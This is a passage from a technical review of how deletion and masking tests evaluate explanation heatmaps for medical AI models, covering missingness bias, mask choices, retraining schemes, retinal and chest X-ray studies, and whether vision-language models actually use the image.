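missingness bias = D_KL(masked ‖ clean) = the sum over classes c of m(c) × ln[m(c) / q(c)]

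Here m(c) is the fraction of masked inputs that the model assigns to class c, and q(c) is the same fraction for clean inputs. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of frequencies match. The tester chooses the masked units at random. If a model labels 50% of the clean scans "tumor" but 26% of the masked ones, its bias is 0.26 × ln(0.26/0.5) + 0.74 × ln(0.74/0.5) = 0.12.

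The measure is crude because it counts only totals, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. A model that handled missing evidence perfectly also wouldn't always score zero. With everything hidden, the best guess for every patient is the most common class. If that class makes up 60% of predictions on clean inputs, the bias is ln(1/0.6) = 0.51. Some of the shift at high masking rates may therefore be a reasonable response to missing evidence.

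Sridhar and colleagues measured the bias on eight medical datasets, using a vision transformer for images, the language model Llama 3.1 8B for text and XGBoost, which combines decision trees, for tables. They averaged over masking rates up to about 90%:

| Data | Usual fill | Other fill | Built-in masking | Masked fine-tuning | MCal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brain MRI | 0.118 | 0.151 | 0.140 | 0.001 | 0.007 |
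| Chest X-rays | 0.170 | 0.097 | 0.150 | 0.027 | 0.009 |
| Breast tissue slides | 0.187 | 0.420 | 0.154 | 0.022 | 0.004 |
| Medical exam questions (MedQA) | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.027 | 0.170 | 0.001 |
| Medical exam questions (MedMCQA) | 0.189 | 0.259 | 0.140 | 0.152 | 0.009 |
| Table (PhysioNet) | 0.117 | 0.120 | 0.081 | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| Table (breast cancer) | 0.102 | 0.144 | 0.213 | 0.006 | below 0.001 |
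| Table (fetal heart monitoring) | 0.106 | 0.070 | 0.285 | 0.007 | 0.003 |

The usual fill is a black patch for images, a placeholder word for text, or the average value for a measurement. With these fills, the bias is between 0.10 and 0.19 in every case. Switching to another fill (the average pixel color for images, deletion for words) increased the bias about as often as it reduced it, and more than doubled it on the tissue slides. For tabular data, the paper describes both fills as the average value but reports different numbers for them, which is puzzling.

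### Correcting the output instead of the input

MCal, the method in the last column, corrects the model's output without changing the mask or the model. For a masked input, the model produces a vector z of raw class scores, and MCal replaces it with Wz + b. Sridhar and colleagues fit the matrix W and the vector b on pairs of clean and masked inputs, so that the corrected prediction for the masked input matches the model's own label for the clean one. For a model with four classes, this requires fitting 20 numbers, which takes seconds. The fitting problem is convex, so ordinary training finds the best correction of this form. Sridhar and colleagues recommend fitting a separate correction for each masking rate because the bias varies with the rate.

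MCal reduced the bias to below 0.01 on all eight datasets and beat fine-tuning on masked inputs on seven of them. The comparison slightly favors MCal because it had a separate correction for every masking rate, while the fine-tuned models were trained with each unit hidden half the time. With a single correction for all rates, MCal usually did worse than fine-tuning.

Sridhar and colleagues conclude that the bias is often superficial. That seems plausible to me for the images, since the linear adjustment also improved accuracy on masked inputs, and it can't restore information that the masked output has lost.

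It is less clear that the correction improves explanations. LIME and SHAP explanations of the brain MRI model had smaller sufficiency gaps after it, but MCal trains masked predictions to agree with clean ones, so the gap should shrink for randomly chosen patches too. Comprehensiveness, which Sridhar and colleagues call sensitivity, also fell. They count this as a gain in robustness, but it would count against an explanation being tested. A tester who uses MCal should rerun the random control on the corrected model and check how much better the explanations score than random patches.

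*Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* finds that models give unreliable probabilities when their inputs are altered to produce explanations, and recalibrates the models so that their confidence matches their accuracy.

### Compared with what?

Even if the replacement is realistic and the model handles it well, the change in output depends on what the tester compares the evidence with. For example, an invented risk score might equal 2 × lactate + 1 × heart rate, with both measured in standard deviations above the average patient. One patient has a lactate of 0.5 and a heart rate of 3. Replacing each value with the average lowers the score by 1 for lactate and 3 for heart rate, so heart rate matters more. Shifting each value by half a standard deviation changes the score by 1 for lactate and 0.5 for heart rate, so lactate matters more.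 Both results are correct, because this patient's score is high mainly due to heart rate but is more sensitive to changes in lactate.

*Back to the Baseline* proves that, for linear models, which explanation method scores best depends on how the tester removes evidence. If the tester replaces values with zero, methods that use the input's own values, such as Integrated Gradients and RISE, get the best possible deletion score. If the tester adds random noise instead, plain gradient maps and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, do best.

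The paper also compared eleven fills on image networks and found a trade-off. Fills that removed more information produced images less like the training data. Most fills weren't neutral either, because the network confidently predicted a class for an image containing only the fill. Insertion ranked explanation methods more consistently across fills than deletion did, but about 80% of the insertion score built up while the image was still out-of-distribution. The paper's own fill is an image computed for each network so that the network's last hidden layer outputs zero. This fill improves the trade-off, but the image varies greatly between networks.

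### The options

| Method | What replaces the evidence | What the change in output measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant value | Black, zero or an average | The effect of this value compared with that one, plus any disruption |
| Blur or interpolation | A smoothed version, or values from the surroundings | The effect of detail that the fill doesn't preserve |
| Generated healthy tissue | Normal anatomy from a generative model | The effect of the abnormality, if the generator removes only that |
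| Averaging over plausible values | Many possible values in turn | What the evidence adds to the rest of the input |
| Attention masking | Nothing; the network skips the unit | The effect of leaving the unit out of the computation |
| Training with masks | Any of the above | The reliance of the newly trained model |
| Retraining after removal | A fixed value, in the training data too | Whether the remaining data contain enough information |
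| Adversarial values | Values chosen to mislead the model | How easily changes to this evidence mislead the model |

Generated healthy tissue comes closest to showing the same patient without the disease. Geiger and colleagues built two generators for it. One adjusts a compressed version of the image until the classifier's output moves toward "healthy". The other, a diffusion model, adds noise and removes it again while steering toward a healthy image, without using the classifier. When the generated images served as references for Integrated Gradients, less of the heatmap fell outside the annotated disease than with a black image. The share outside was at best 72% instead of 85% on manometry, and 85% instead of 92% on chest X-rays. However, agreement with annotations measures plausibility. The generators also altered much more than the disease, since between 87% and 97% of the raw difference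 between the original images and their healthy versions lay outside the annotated regions.

The same researchers ran masking tests with three simple fills but decided not to rely on them, because the results varied with the fill and a heatmap restricted to the annotated disease didn't consistently score among the best. The variation is a real problem for the tests. The heatmap result is weaker evidence against them, because the classifier may use information outside the annotations. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate this effect from disruption caused by the fill.

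Averaging over plausible values can hide a value's importance when the rest of the record contains the same information. Suppose a model uses only the lactate result, and the nurse's note also says that lactate is high. If the tester draws replacements from patients with similar notes, the replacements will be high too, so the prediction will barely move and lactate will look unimportant even though the model relies on it entirely. Drawing from all patients avoids this but creates contradictory records, such as one with a normal lactate result and a note saying it is high.

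In transformers, patches or words exchange information through a step called attention. Attention masking blocks the selected units at that step, so they don't need to be replaced with anything. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, consider it the most principled of the four masks they compared on breast MRI. But a network that has always received complete images may respond oddly to gaps. Sridhar and colleagues found that built-in masking greatly reduced the bias on one set of exam questions, slightly increased it on brain MRI, and more than doubled it on two of the tabular datasets, where XGBoost used its own handling of missing values.

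Fine-tuning a model on randomly masked inputs makes inputs with gaps resemble its training data. This worked well on the images and tables but hardly at all on the exam questions. It requires access to the model's weights, and the test results apply to the fine-tuned model, which may rely on different evidence from the original because training with half the input hidden favors the use of backup evidence. A hospital that tests the fine-tuned version should therefore also use that version for patients.

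### Removing and retraining

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues published ROAR (remove and retrain), an influential early attempt to separate the effect of losing important pixels from the effect of disrupting the image. They removed the pixels that an explanation ranked highest, retrained the network on the altered images and measured how far accuracy fell. Because the new network had trained on images with gaps, the fall was not due to unfamiliarity with them. As Poolpol and colleagues recount, several attribution methods did little better than random rankings.

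However, ROAR tests what the data contain, while a clinician needs to know what this model used. Suppose a heatmap correctly shows that the pneumonia model depends on the metal marker. If a tester removes the marker from every film and retrains, the new network can identify the hospital from other parts of the image. Its accuracy therefore stays high, and the heatmap fails the test even though it was correct about the original model.

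Retraining can also let the new network learn the diagnosis from the position of the gaps, for example if a heatmap method tends to remove the lower lungs from pneumonia films and the heart from others. ROAD, which Rong and colleagues introduced in 2022, addresses this problem by dropping retraining and filling each gap from neighboring pixels, with a little noise added to make the filled area harder to recognize. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) credits ROAD with showing that the shape of a mask reveals the class.

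Later work has kept parts of both methods. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) uses ROAD's fill, while F-Fidelity replaces full retraining with fine-tuning on random masks that don't depend on any explanation. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2026) returns to retraining because masking causes a distribution shift for an already trained model.

### Adversarial values

Adversarial information masking (AIM) takes its replacement values from an attack on the model. Hsieh and colleagues start from the original input plus a little random noise and change it in ten small steps, each in the direction that most increases the model's error. They limit the total change to an amount at which replacing the whole input brings accuracy down to about chance. To mask a unit, they copy its values from the altered input.

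They compared AIM with zero masking and a ROAD-style fill on images, audio and EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The EEG tasks involved imagined movements, responses to events and responses to periodic stimuli, and they masked electrodes, time windows or frequency bands. The scores below are areas between the least-relevant-first and most-relevant-first curves, which Hsieh and colleagues compute from accuracy. Higher is better, and a random ranking should score about zero. In each pair, the first score is for the method ranked best under AIM and the second is for the method ranked best under zero masking.

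| Data | Best method under AIM | Best method under zero masking | Their scores under AIM | Their scores under zero masking | Random ranking (AIM; zero masking) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Images | Smooth Grad-CAM++ | Grad-CAM | 0.538; 0.533 | 0.536; 0.555 | 0.000; −0.001 |
| Audio waveforms | Gradient, absolute | Integrated Gradients, absolute | 0.261; 0.174 | 0.108; 0.302 | 0.003; 0.003 |
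| Audio spectrograms | SmoothGrad, absolute | SmoothGrad | 0.431; 0.003 | 0.241; 0.268 | 0.001; 0.002 |
| EEG electrodes | SmoothGrad, squared | Integrated Gradients | 0.137; 0.010 | 0.182; 0.500 | 0.001; 0.046 |
| EEG time windows | SmoothGrad, squared | Integrated Gradients | 0.098; 0.045 | 0.406; 0.501 | 0.003; 0.126 |
| EEG frequencies | Gradient | SmoothGrad | 0.258; 0.250 | 0.718; 0.735 | 0.003; 0.069 |

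Zero masking and AIM favor different methods in all six domains. On images and EEG frequencies, the differences are tiny compared with the variation across datasets and models, so the choice matters little. The disagreement is serious on EEG electrodes, where Integrated Gradients is clearly the best method under zero masking but hardly better than random under AIM.

Hsieh and colleagues argue that AIM is more reliable, partly because random rankings score closer to zero under it. The table supports this for EEG, but zero masking does about as well on images and audio. A random score near zero also doesn't show that the mask is neutral, because with enough random draws the two curves should coincide even if the mask badly disrupts the model. With zero masking, random rankings score near zero on images, yet black patches alone changed the prediction from "tumor" to "healthy" in the brain MRI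 example. A large random score is still a warning, perhaps about too few draws or about how the test selects time windows and frequency bands.

They also argue that AIM is more consistent. It gave the best agreement between rankings from the two masking orders in 30 of 48 combinations of dataset, model and domain, including 17 of the 27 EEG combinations. They caution that high agreement doesn't rule out bias.

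The main objection to AIM is that adversarial values don't represent missing evidence. A small adversarial change can make the network misclassify an image in which a radiologist can still plainly see the tumor. Reducing accuracy to chance doesn't show that the evidence is gone, because distorted evidence can lower accuracy as much as missing evidence does. In the invented risk score, an attack that can shift each value by 0.2 changes the score by 0.4 through lactate and by 0.2 through heart rate, whatever the patient's values are. AIM would therefore rank lactate first even for a patient whose lactate is exactly average.

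For a linear model, the best ranking under AIM orders inputs by the absolute value of their weights. This may explain much of the table. Methods that ignore the sign of the gradient perform best on audio and on EEG electrodes and time windows, while the plain signed gradient scores below 0.01 in all four of those domains. EEG frequencies are the exception, and Hsieh and colleagues point out that taking absolute values distorts frequency information, turning a 10 Hz wave into one that repeats at 20 Hz. Zero masking similarly favors Integrated Gradients, which testers often compute with zero as the reference. The two masks may give different results on EEG electrodes because AIM measures how sensitive the model is to each electrode, while zero masking measures the effect of setting the electrode's signal to zero.

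## Medical images: does the highlighted region drive the prediction?

To run a deletion test on a scan, the tester first divides it into patches. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of malaria classifiers, uses 196 patches per image, each 16 by 16 pixels. The tester averages the heatmap over each patch, ranks the patches and masks them starting with the highest-ranked, perhaps ten at a time. After each step, the tester records the model's probability for the class it originally predicted. The deletion score is the average of these probabilities. As a control, the tester also masks the patches in several random orders.

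In the invented pneumonia film from site A, the model's probability of 0.86 depended on a metal marker in the corner and fell to 0.30 without it. Suppose for simplicity that the marker fits into one patch and no other patch matters. A heatmap that ranks the marker first scores about 0.30, because the probability is low from the first step on. A random order reaches the marker halfway through on average, so it scores about 0.58. The heatmap on the lung, which a radiologist would prefer, scores about 0.86 if it ranks the corner last, far worse than the random order.

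Real curves are harder to read because the mask disturbs the model too.

### The same heatmaps under four masks

Poolpol and colleagues measured how much the mask matters on breast MRI. They used 1,022 single-breast scans labeled as no lesion, benign or malignant, and kept 116 for testing. Their model is a vision transformer that processes each slice of a scan separately and then combines the results. It classified 57% of the test scans correctly.

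They compared seven heatmap methods. Last-layer attention and attention rollout use only the transformer's attention weights. Grad-SAM, Gradient Attention Rollout and GMAR combine those weights with gradients. The other two are Grad-CAM and a variant of it, HiResCAM. Three of the four masks replace a patch with a fixed brightness, and the fourth is attention masking. These are the deletion scores for the five methods that use gradients (lower is better):

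| Order of masking | Black | Scan's minimum brightness | White | Attention masking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| GMAR | 0.355 | 0.376 | 0.369 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Lead of the best method over random | 0.009 | 0.153 | 0.077 | 0.176 |

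With attention masking, all five methods clearly beat random order. An auditor who changed only the mask, using black patches instead, would conclude that the heatmaps are no better than chance.

The best scores hardly differ between masks, ranging from 0.323 to 0.346. Scores for random order vary much more, from 0.355 to 0.512. So the mask mainly affects what happens when unimportant patches are removed, and a deletion score of 0.34 means little without the random-order score for the same mask.

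With black patches, the model's output probably stops depending on the scan after the first few steps, so the order of the remaining patches would make no difference. Poolpol and colleagues average the scores over the three classes. If the model returned the same three probabilities for every masked scan, that average would be exactly 1/3, because the probabilities add up to 1. When patches are blacked out in random order, the average over the whole curve is 0.355, which is close to 1/3.

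The black fill seems to cause trouble because it is outside the range of real scans, rather than because it is dark. "Black" in this study means ten standard deviations below average brightness, which is darker than anything in the test scans. Each scan's minimum brightness is also dark, but the model has processed such values before, and with that fill Grad-CAM outperforms random order by 0.153.

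Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the mask, but I think their table only weakly supports this. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout are the top two under every mask, and HiResCAM is always last. The top two never differ by more than 0.010, well within the confidence intervals. The mask instead affects whether a heatmap can be distinguished from chance in the test.

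They also prefer attention masking partly because it separates the methods better. A wide separation is necessary for a useful test but doesn't prove that the mask is right. Masking through attention might unfairly favor heatmaps built from attention weights, but that probably doesn't explain the result, because Grad-CAM ties for first place without using attention weights.

Clinicians look at the brightest region, so the early part of the curve matters most to them. Over the first 30% of patches masked, the model's confidence averages about 0.58 in random order, 0.39 for Grad-CAM and 0.37 for Gradient Attention Rollout. Grad-CAM also does better than random order on insertion, scoring 0.637 against 0.505. For this model, the regions that these two methods highlight do drive the prediction on average. A reader could not have picked out these two methods by looking at the maps. In the malignant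 case that Poolpol and colleagues show, all the gradient-based maps highlight the lesion, and Grad-CAM's is the most diffuse.

The model finds only 53% of the malignant cases. Poolpol and colleagues rightly respond that faithfulness concerns what the model does, however well it performs. But the same two methods might not perform best on a model accurate enough for a hospital to use.

### Which class does the heatmap explain?

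A deletion test tracks the probability of one class, such as "malignant". Grad-CAM can produce a map for that class, showing what supports "malignant" as opposed to "benign". Attention weights aren't specific to a class, so they show where the model gathered any information, including information that counted against the prediction. Masking that information may raise the probability. Comparing the two methods directly on a deletion test therefore favors class-specific maps.

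To even this out, Poolpol and colleagues also built a version of each gradient-based method that averages its maps over the three classes and ignores the sign of the gradients. The deletion scores below use attention masking, and deleting in random order again gives 0.512.

| Method | For one class | Averaged over classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 |
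| Grad-SAM | 0.412 | 0.403 |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.421 |
| GMAR | 0.445 | 0.444 |
| Last-layer attention | – | 0.407 |
| Attention rollout | – | 0.413 |

(GMAR scores 0.445 here and 0.412 in the comparison of masks, a difference that Poolpol and colleagues don't explain.)

Grad-CAM easily outperforms last-layer attention when it can use the class (0.336 versus 0.407), but does clearly worse when it can't. Poolpol and colleagues infer that part of its advantage comes from using the class. However, the averaging they use to remove the class may also damage Grad-CAM in other ways, and they don't claim it is the best method.

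Whether the advantage is unfair depends on the purpose of the comparison. A developer who wants to know which technique best traces information through the network should compare the two groups separately. A radiologist who wants to know why the model predicted "malignant" needs a map for that class, and can reasonably count the advantage in Grad-CAM's favor.

### Scores in three retinal studies

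Three studies of retinal photographs, all from 2026, report deletion and insertion scores for new classifiers. They support quite different conclusions.

Abinash and Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *A quantum-inspired cross-attention fusion network for multi-class eye disease classification*, tested 20 photographs, five for each of four classes. Their classifier is accurate, but its confidence on the test set averages only 0.651 and peaks at 0.716. The deletion score for cataract is 0.640, so masking lowered the probability by less than 0.08 on average, even if every cataract photograph started at 0.716. The insertion score is 0.618, so the model already favored cataract when little of the photograph was visible. A likely cause is missingness bias, since masking can lower contrast and sharpness across the whole photograph, as a cataract does.

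Glaucoma has the lowest, and therefore best, deletion score, at 0.331. Abinash and Krishnamoorthy suggest that the model relies on a compact region for this class, but they warn that the sample is small. The spread across the five photographs is 0.176. If that is a standard deviation, the standard error is about 0.08, and the next-lowest class, at 0.507, is about two standard errors away. The model also recognizes glaucoma least well, so the score may be low partly because the curves started lower. Results like these can justify a larger test with a random control, but not a ranking of the classes.

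Santo, Bhoyan and colleagues (2026), in *MaxGRNet*, used nearly 400 photographs, so sample size isn't the problem. They computed Grad-CAM maps for three different classifiers, blurred the photographs in 50 steps and compared the scores:

| Classifier | Insertion score | Deletion score | Insertion minus deletion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MaxGRNet | 0.661 | 0.528 | 0.133 |
| MaxViT-T | 0.619 | 0.562 | 0.057 |
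| ResNet50 | 0.705 | 0.611 | 0.094 |

ResNet50 has the best insertion score and the worst deletion score. Santo and colleagues call this a mixed result, but a simpler explanation is that ResNet50 stays more confident on blurred photographs, whichever part is blurred. That would raise both scores even if the maps were equally faithful. The last column, which I calculated from the other two, removes this effect, since a random order should score about zero on it.

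MaxGRNet still comes first by that measure, which gives some support to the claim that its explanations are the best of the three. But the range of possible scores may differ between classifiers, the problem that Edin and colleagues identified, and Santo and colleagues didn't normalize for it. Their very small p-values, down to about 10⁻¹², show that the differences between the areas aren't noise, but those differences may come from the classifiers rather than the maps. The finding that Grad-CAM order beat random order on both curves within MaxGRNet is better supported.

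Alghamdi, Alsolami and Saleh (2026), in *Per-Lesion Mask-Supervised Attention for Multi-Label Diabetic Retinopathy Lesion Detection*, deal with the starting point directly. Their network looks for four signs of diabetic eye disease and produces a separate attention map for each. Besides the deletion score, they report the drop from the original probability, which is the AOPC under another name. On DDR, one of their two main test sets, the results are:

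| Lesion | Original probability | Deletion score | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hemorrhages | 0.910 | 0.540 | 0.370 |
| Microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels) | 0.857 | 0.495 | 0.362 |
| Hard exudates (fatty deposits) | 0.861 | 0.603 | 0.258 |
| Soft exudates (pale, fluffy patches) | 0.692 | 0.459 | 0.233 |

Soft exudates have the best (lowest) deletion score but the smallest drop. Their score is low mostly because the network gave them a fairly low probability before any masking.

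The main experiment compares two versions of the network, only one of which was trained to place each attention map on the lesions that experts had outlined. The drop was larger with this extra training for all four lesion types on both test sets. The largest relative difference was for hard exudates on the second set, where the drop was 0.164 with the extra training and 0.029 without it.

Correcting for the starting point also reverses one of the insertion results. For hard exudates on DDR, the raw insertion score is higher without the extra training (0.878) than with it (0.859). But insertion starts from a blurred photograph, and blurring leaves much of a bright deposit visible. Without the extra training, the model already gives the blurred photographs a probability of 0.780, compared with 0.681 with it. The gain over the starting probability is therefore 0.098 without the extra training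 and 0.178 with it.

Hemorrhages on DDR are an exception, since even the gain is higher without the extra training (0.403 against 0.375). Alghamdi and colleagues checked which pixels were restored first. Without the training, the first 10% covered 59% of the hemorrhage area, compared with 82% with it, and 17% of them lay outside the retina. They infer that the higher score doesn't come from the lesion, which seems right. But if that version of the network does use the surroundings, this doesn't count against the map's faithfulness.

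Measuring each drop from the network's own starting probability removes one difference between the two versions, but not differences in range. The study also has no comparison with masking in random order, so it is unclear how much of each drop would occur whichever pixels the tester masked. The results support the claim that extra training ties the maps more closely to the prediction, but they are weaker evidence of how close that tie is in absolute terms.

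### Hiding a whole sequence

A tester can also choose what to hide without using a heatmap, then check whether the heatmap agrees with the result. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2022) did this early on with brain MRI in *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*. An MRI examination usually includes several sequences, images of the same anatomy taken with different scanner settings. Their network used four sequences to classify gliomas, a type of brain tumor, as lower or high grade.

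They treated each sequence as one evidence unit. Four sequences allow only 16 combinations, so they could set the missing ones to zero and measure the network's accuracy on every combination. From these they calculated a Shapley value for each sequence:

value of a sequence = the average, over all orders of adding the sequences, of the gain in accuracy when this one is added

Then they added up the heatmap within each sequence and checked whether the totals ranked the sequences in the same order. The average Kendall coefficient ranged from 0.27 to 0.87 for 13 of the 16 heatmap methods. The other three, including Grad-CAM, produce one map for all sequences and so can't rank them. That is a practical drawback for neurosurgeons. One in the study reported spending 90% of the reading time on the sequence taken after an injection of contrast dye.

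Jin and colleagues also ran a deletion test. They removed parts of each image in the order a method ranked them, and scored the method by how much faster accuracy fell than with removal in random order. LIME scored highest, at 0.37, and plain gradients were among the worst, at 0.05. The ranking was very different on synthetic scans, where the network relied on the shape of the tumor in one known sequence. Only 5% of LIME's map for that sequence lay on the tumor, compared with 49% for Guided Backpropagation, the best method.

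The two results come from different networks, and LIME assigns scores to large regions, which extend past the edge of a tumor. LIME may also have scored well on deletion partly because its own procedure resembles a deletion test.

Jin and colleagues conclude that all 16 methods fail clinical requirements. The synthetic scans support this fairly well. The deletion margins are harder to judge, because the largest possible margin is unknown and 0.37 could be close to it. The six neurosurgeons' ratings of the maps are also inconclusive, because the raters barely agreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.16).

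### Hiding the anatomy

If a disease shows up in the lungs, a model shouldn't be able to detect it on a film with the lungs removed. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, tried this on 93,203 chest X-rays from a public collection called PadChest. They looked at five conditions: pneumonia, an enlarged heart, collapsed lung tissue, and air or fluid around the lungs. They trained the same type of network on five versions of the films:

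- the full film
- the film with the lungs cut out along their outline
- the film with a rectangle around the lungs cut out
- only the lungs
- only the rectangle

All five networks reached an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.93 for fluid around the lungs when each was tested on films masked in the same way as its training films. The network trained without the whole rectangle scored at least 0.74 on every condition, and its lowest score was for pneumonia.

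Some of this could come from ordinary facts about the patient that are visible elsewhere on the film. Sourget and colleagues therefore fitted a simple regression to predict each diagnosis from birth year, sex and X-ray beam direction. Its scores ranged from 0.60 (pneumonia) to 0.77 (enlarged heart). Predictions from the films without lungs scored higher, so these films must contain further information about the diagnosis.

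As with ROAR, this shows what the data contain. To find out what a normal network uses, Sourget and colleagues gave masked films to the network trained on full ones. For every condition, it did better on films with the lungs masked than on films showing only the lungs. With only the lungs visible, it was near or below chance for pneumonia, collapsed tissue and fluid. When they enlarged the mask over the lungs, the AUROC for pneumonia stayed above chance until the mask covered the whole film.

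Measuring the AUROC has an advantage over measuring the drop in probability. If a mask lowers the probability by a similar amount for every patient, their ranking stays the same. If it disrupts the predictions more severely, the AUROC moves toward 0.5. Neither effect can make a network rank sick patients above healthy ones. A high AUROC with the lungs masked is therefore good evidence that the network uses information from outside the lungs, provided that the mask itself doesn't supply any.

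The poor result with lungs alone is less convincing, because removing everything else produces a very unusual image. The network's internal representation of that image has a similarity of 0.76 to its representation of the full film (1 is identical), compared with 0.90 for a film with the lungs removed. When a rectangle around the lungs is kept instead of their exact outline, similarity rises to 0.89 and performance recovers. Sourget and colleagues suggest that the network uses parts of the image near the lungs, which the rectangle includes. But the network may also just perform better on a less unusual image, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

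Some of the information outside the lungs is medically relevant rather than a shortcut. The heart stays visible when only the lungs are masked, and fluid can collect just beyond the lung outline. To find out how much a clinician could still see, Sourget and colleagues showed masked films to a radiology resident, who found 2 of the 35 conditions present on films without lungs. One of the two was an enlarged heart. The resident was the only reader, didn't know the beam direction and found some of the full films difficult too, but 2 out of 35 is low enough to suggest that the network mostly uses something other than signs a clinician could see.

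SHAP maps highlighted one possible shortcut, pacemakers, which the network used as a sign of an enlarged heart. Pacemakers and enlarged hearts often occur together, but the device and its wires do not enlarge the heart. On films without lungs, the maps also highlighted areas at the edge of the image for no apparent reason. Removing anatomy can reveal that a shortcut exists, but identifying it takes further work.

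Shortcuts should fail at other hospitals, so Sourget and colleagues tested the networks on full films from a different collection. The networks trained without lungs scored only 0.51 to 0.63. However, those trained only on the lungs or the rectangle scored 0.51 to 0.67, so shortcuts alone can't explain the drop.

*Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* gives a little more support. Models trained only on the lung region did slightly worse than full-film models on patients from a British hospital center, but two of them did slightly better on international data. The researchers attribute the worse performance to the lung-only models being unable to use shortcuts, such as writing on the films. That would fit both results if the writing was informative only at some sites, though the differences are small.

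### When the mask gives away the answer

The shape of the masked area can reveal the diagnosis. An enlarged heart pushes against the inner edge of the left lung, and fluid blunts the lungs' lower corners. A network given a film with the exact shape of the lungs blacked out can still pick up both signs from the outline. Sourget and colleagues therefore also removed a rectangle instead. The high scores on those films show that the outline doesn't fully explain the results, although even a rectangle reveals how large the lungs are. Masking an area of the same size and position on every film would remove that clue too. Another useful control would be to train a network on the outlines alone, with no image inside or around them.

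The problem is clearer in their second experiment, on 1,345 retinal photographs. Doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, by comparing the size of the disc with the hollow at its center, called the cup. At first the results look just as they should:

| Visible part of the photograph | AUROC for glaucoma |
| --- | --- |
| Everything | 0.68 |
| Only the disc, cut along its outline | 0.78 |
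| Only a rectangle around the disc | 0.64 |
| Everything except the disc | 0.58 |
| Everything except the rectangle | 0.44 |

The network does well with the disc and poorly without it. It does better when the image is cropped to the disc's outline than when it is cropped to a rectangle containing the entire disc. This might be because the closer crop removes distracting surroundings, or because the outline reveals the disc's size, which alone is not a sign of glaucoma.

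Sourget and colleagues enlarged the masks for one diagnosis and left the others unchanged. For the network trained on the disc alone, the smallest enlargement raised the AUROC to 1.0, a perfect separation of glaucoma from healthy eyes, although the disease was no easier to see. The test shows that the network responds strongly to the mask, but it doesn't prove that disc size produced the original AUROC of 0.78, because the enlargement also exposes a thin ring of retina.

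SHAP maps of the glaucoma network highlight the disc, among other areas, which would reassure an eye doctor. But a network that measured only the disc's size could produce the same highlight as one that compared the disc with the cup, and covering the disc would lower both networks' predictions.

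## Vision-language models: does the answer depend on the image at all?

An image classifier receives only an image, but a vision-language model also receives text, such as the question "Is pneumonia present?" alongside a chest X-ray, and writes an answer. It may not need the X-ray to answer. If most X-rays paired with that question show pneumonia, a model that always answers "Yes" will usually be right, and its accuracy will look like skill at reading X-rays.

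So an auditor has to find out whether the model relies on the image at all before a heatmap deletion test is worth running. The evidence unit here is a whole modality, meaning one type of input, such as the image or the text. A model relies on the image if its answer depends on which image it receives, and on a region if its answer depends on what that region shows. Reliance on a region implies reliance on the image, but not the reverse. The invented pneumonia model relies heavily on the film because it uses the metal marker, but hardly at all on the lungs.

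### Why removing the image isn't enough

The most direct test is to remove the image and measure how far accuracy falls. Without an image, the model may refuse to answer or give a default answer, so its output may have little to do with how it treats a real film.

In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked models yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, then replaced every X-ray with the same image of random noise or the same photograph of a cat. Other tests in the study show that three of the models do use X-rays. With the replacement images, these three said No whenever they answered a question about a finding. One of them, Gemma-4-26B, responded to the cat photograph 1,562 times with "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest".

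If a model always answers No when the film is removed, its accuracy without the film equals the share of questions whose correct answer is No, which is about 40% here. The same model would score zero if all the films showed disease, and would appear to depend completely on the image. If 90% of the films were normal, it would score 90%, which might be higher than its accuracy with the films.

The result also depends on how the tester removes the image. Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, compared a small general model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with a version trained further on medical images and questions. Replacing the image with a blank grey one lowered accuracy by about the same amount for both, from 56.5% to 43.5% for the original and from 58.8% to 46.3% for the medical version. With no image at all, the original fell to 34.5% but the medical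 version only to 54.8%. The two models look equally dependent on the image in the grey-image test, but the original looks more than five times as dependent when there is no image. Zafar and colleagues take the 54.8% as a sign that the medical version answers largely from the text. That is plausible, but the original may also cope badly with a missing image.

### Another patient's film

A more informative test gives the model a real X-ray that belongs to someone else. Lotfinia and colleagues did this as part of an audit of eight systems on 2,548 questions, all based on X-rays from a public American collection:

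- 452 questions ask about a finding that is present and that a radiologist has marked with a box.
- 1,400 questions ask about findings that may or may not be present. The correct answer is Yes for 650 and No for 750.
- 696 questions ask whether a sentence from a report describes the film, and 576 of those sentences contain a planted error.

For the first two groups, the researchers kept the question and swapped the film for one from another patient. In a same-label swap, both films have the same label for the finding in question. In an opposite-label swap, the finding is labelled present in one film and absent in the other. The last two columns show how many of a system's originally correct answers changed. All figures are percentages.

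| System and release date | Input | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy where the film is needed | Changed, same label | Changed, opposite label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-4-26B (April 2026) | film and question | 68.8 | 63.4 | 22.3 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B (October 2025) | film and question | 65.0 | 61.0 | 25.7 | 48.4 |
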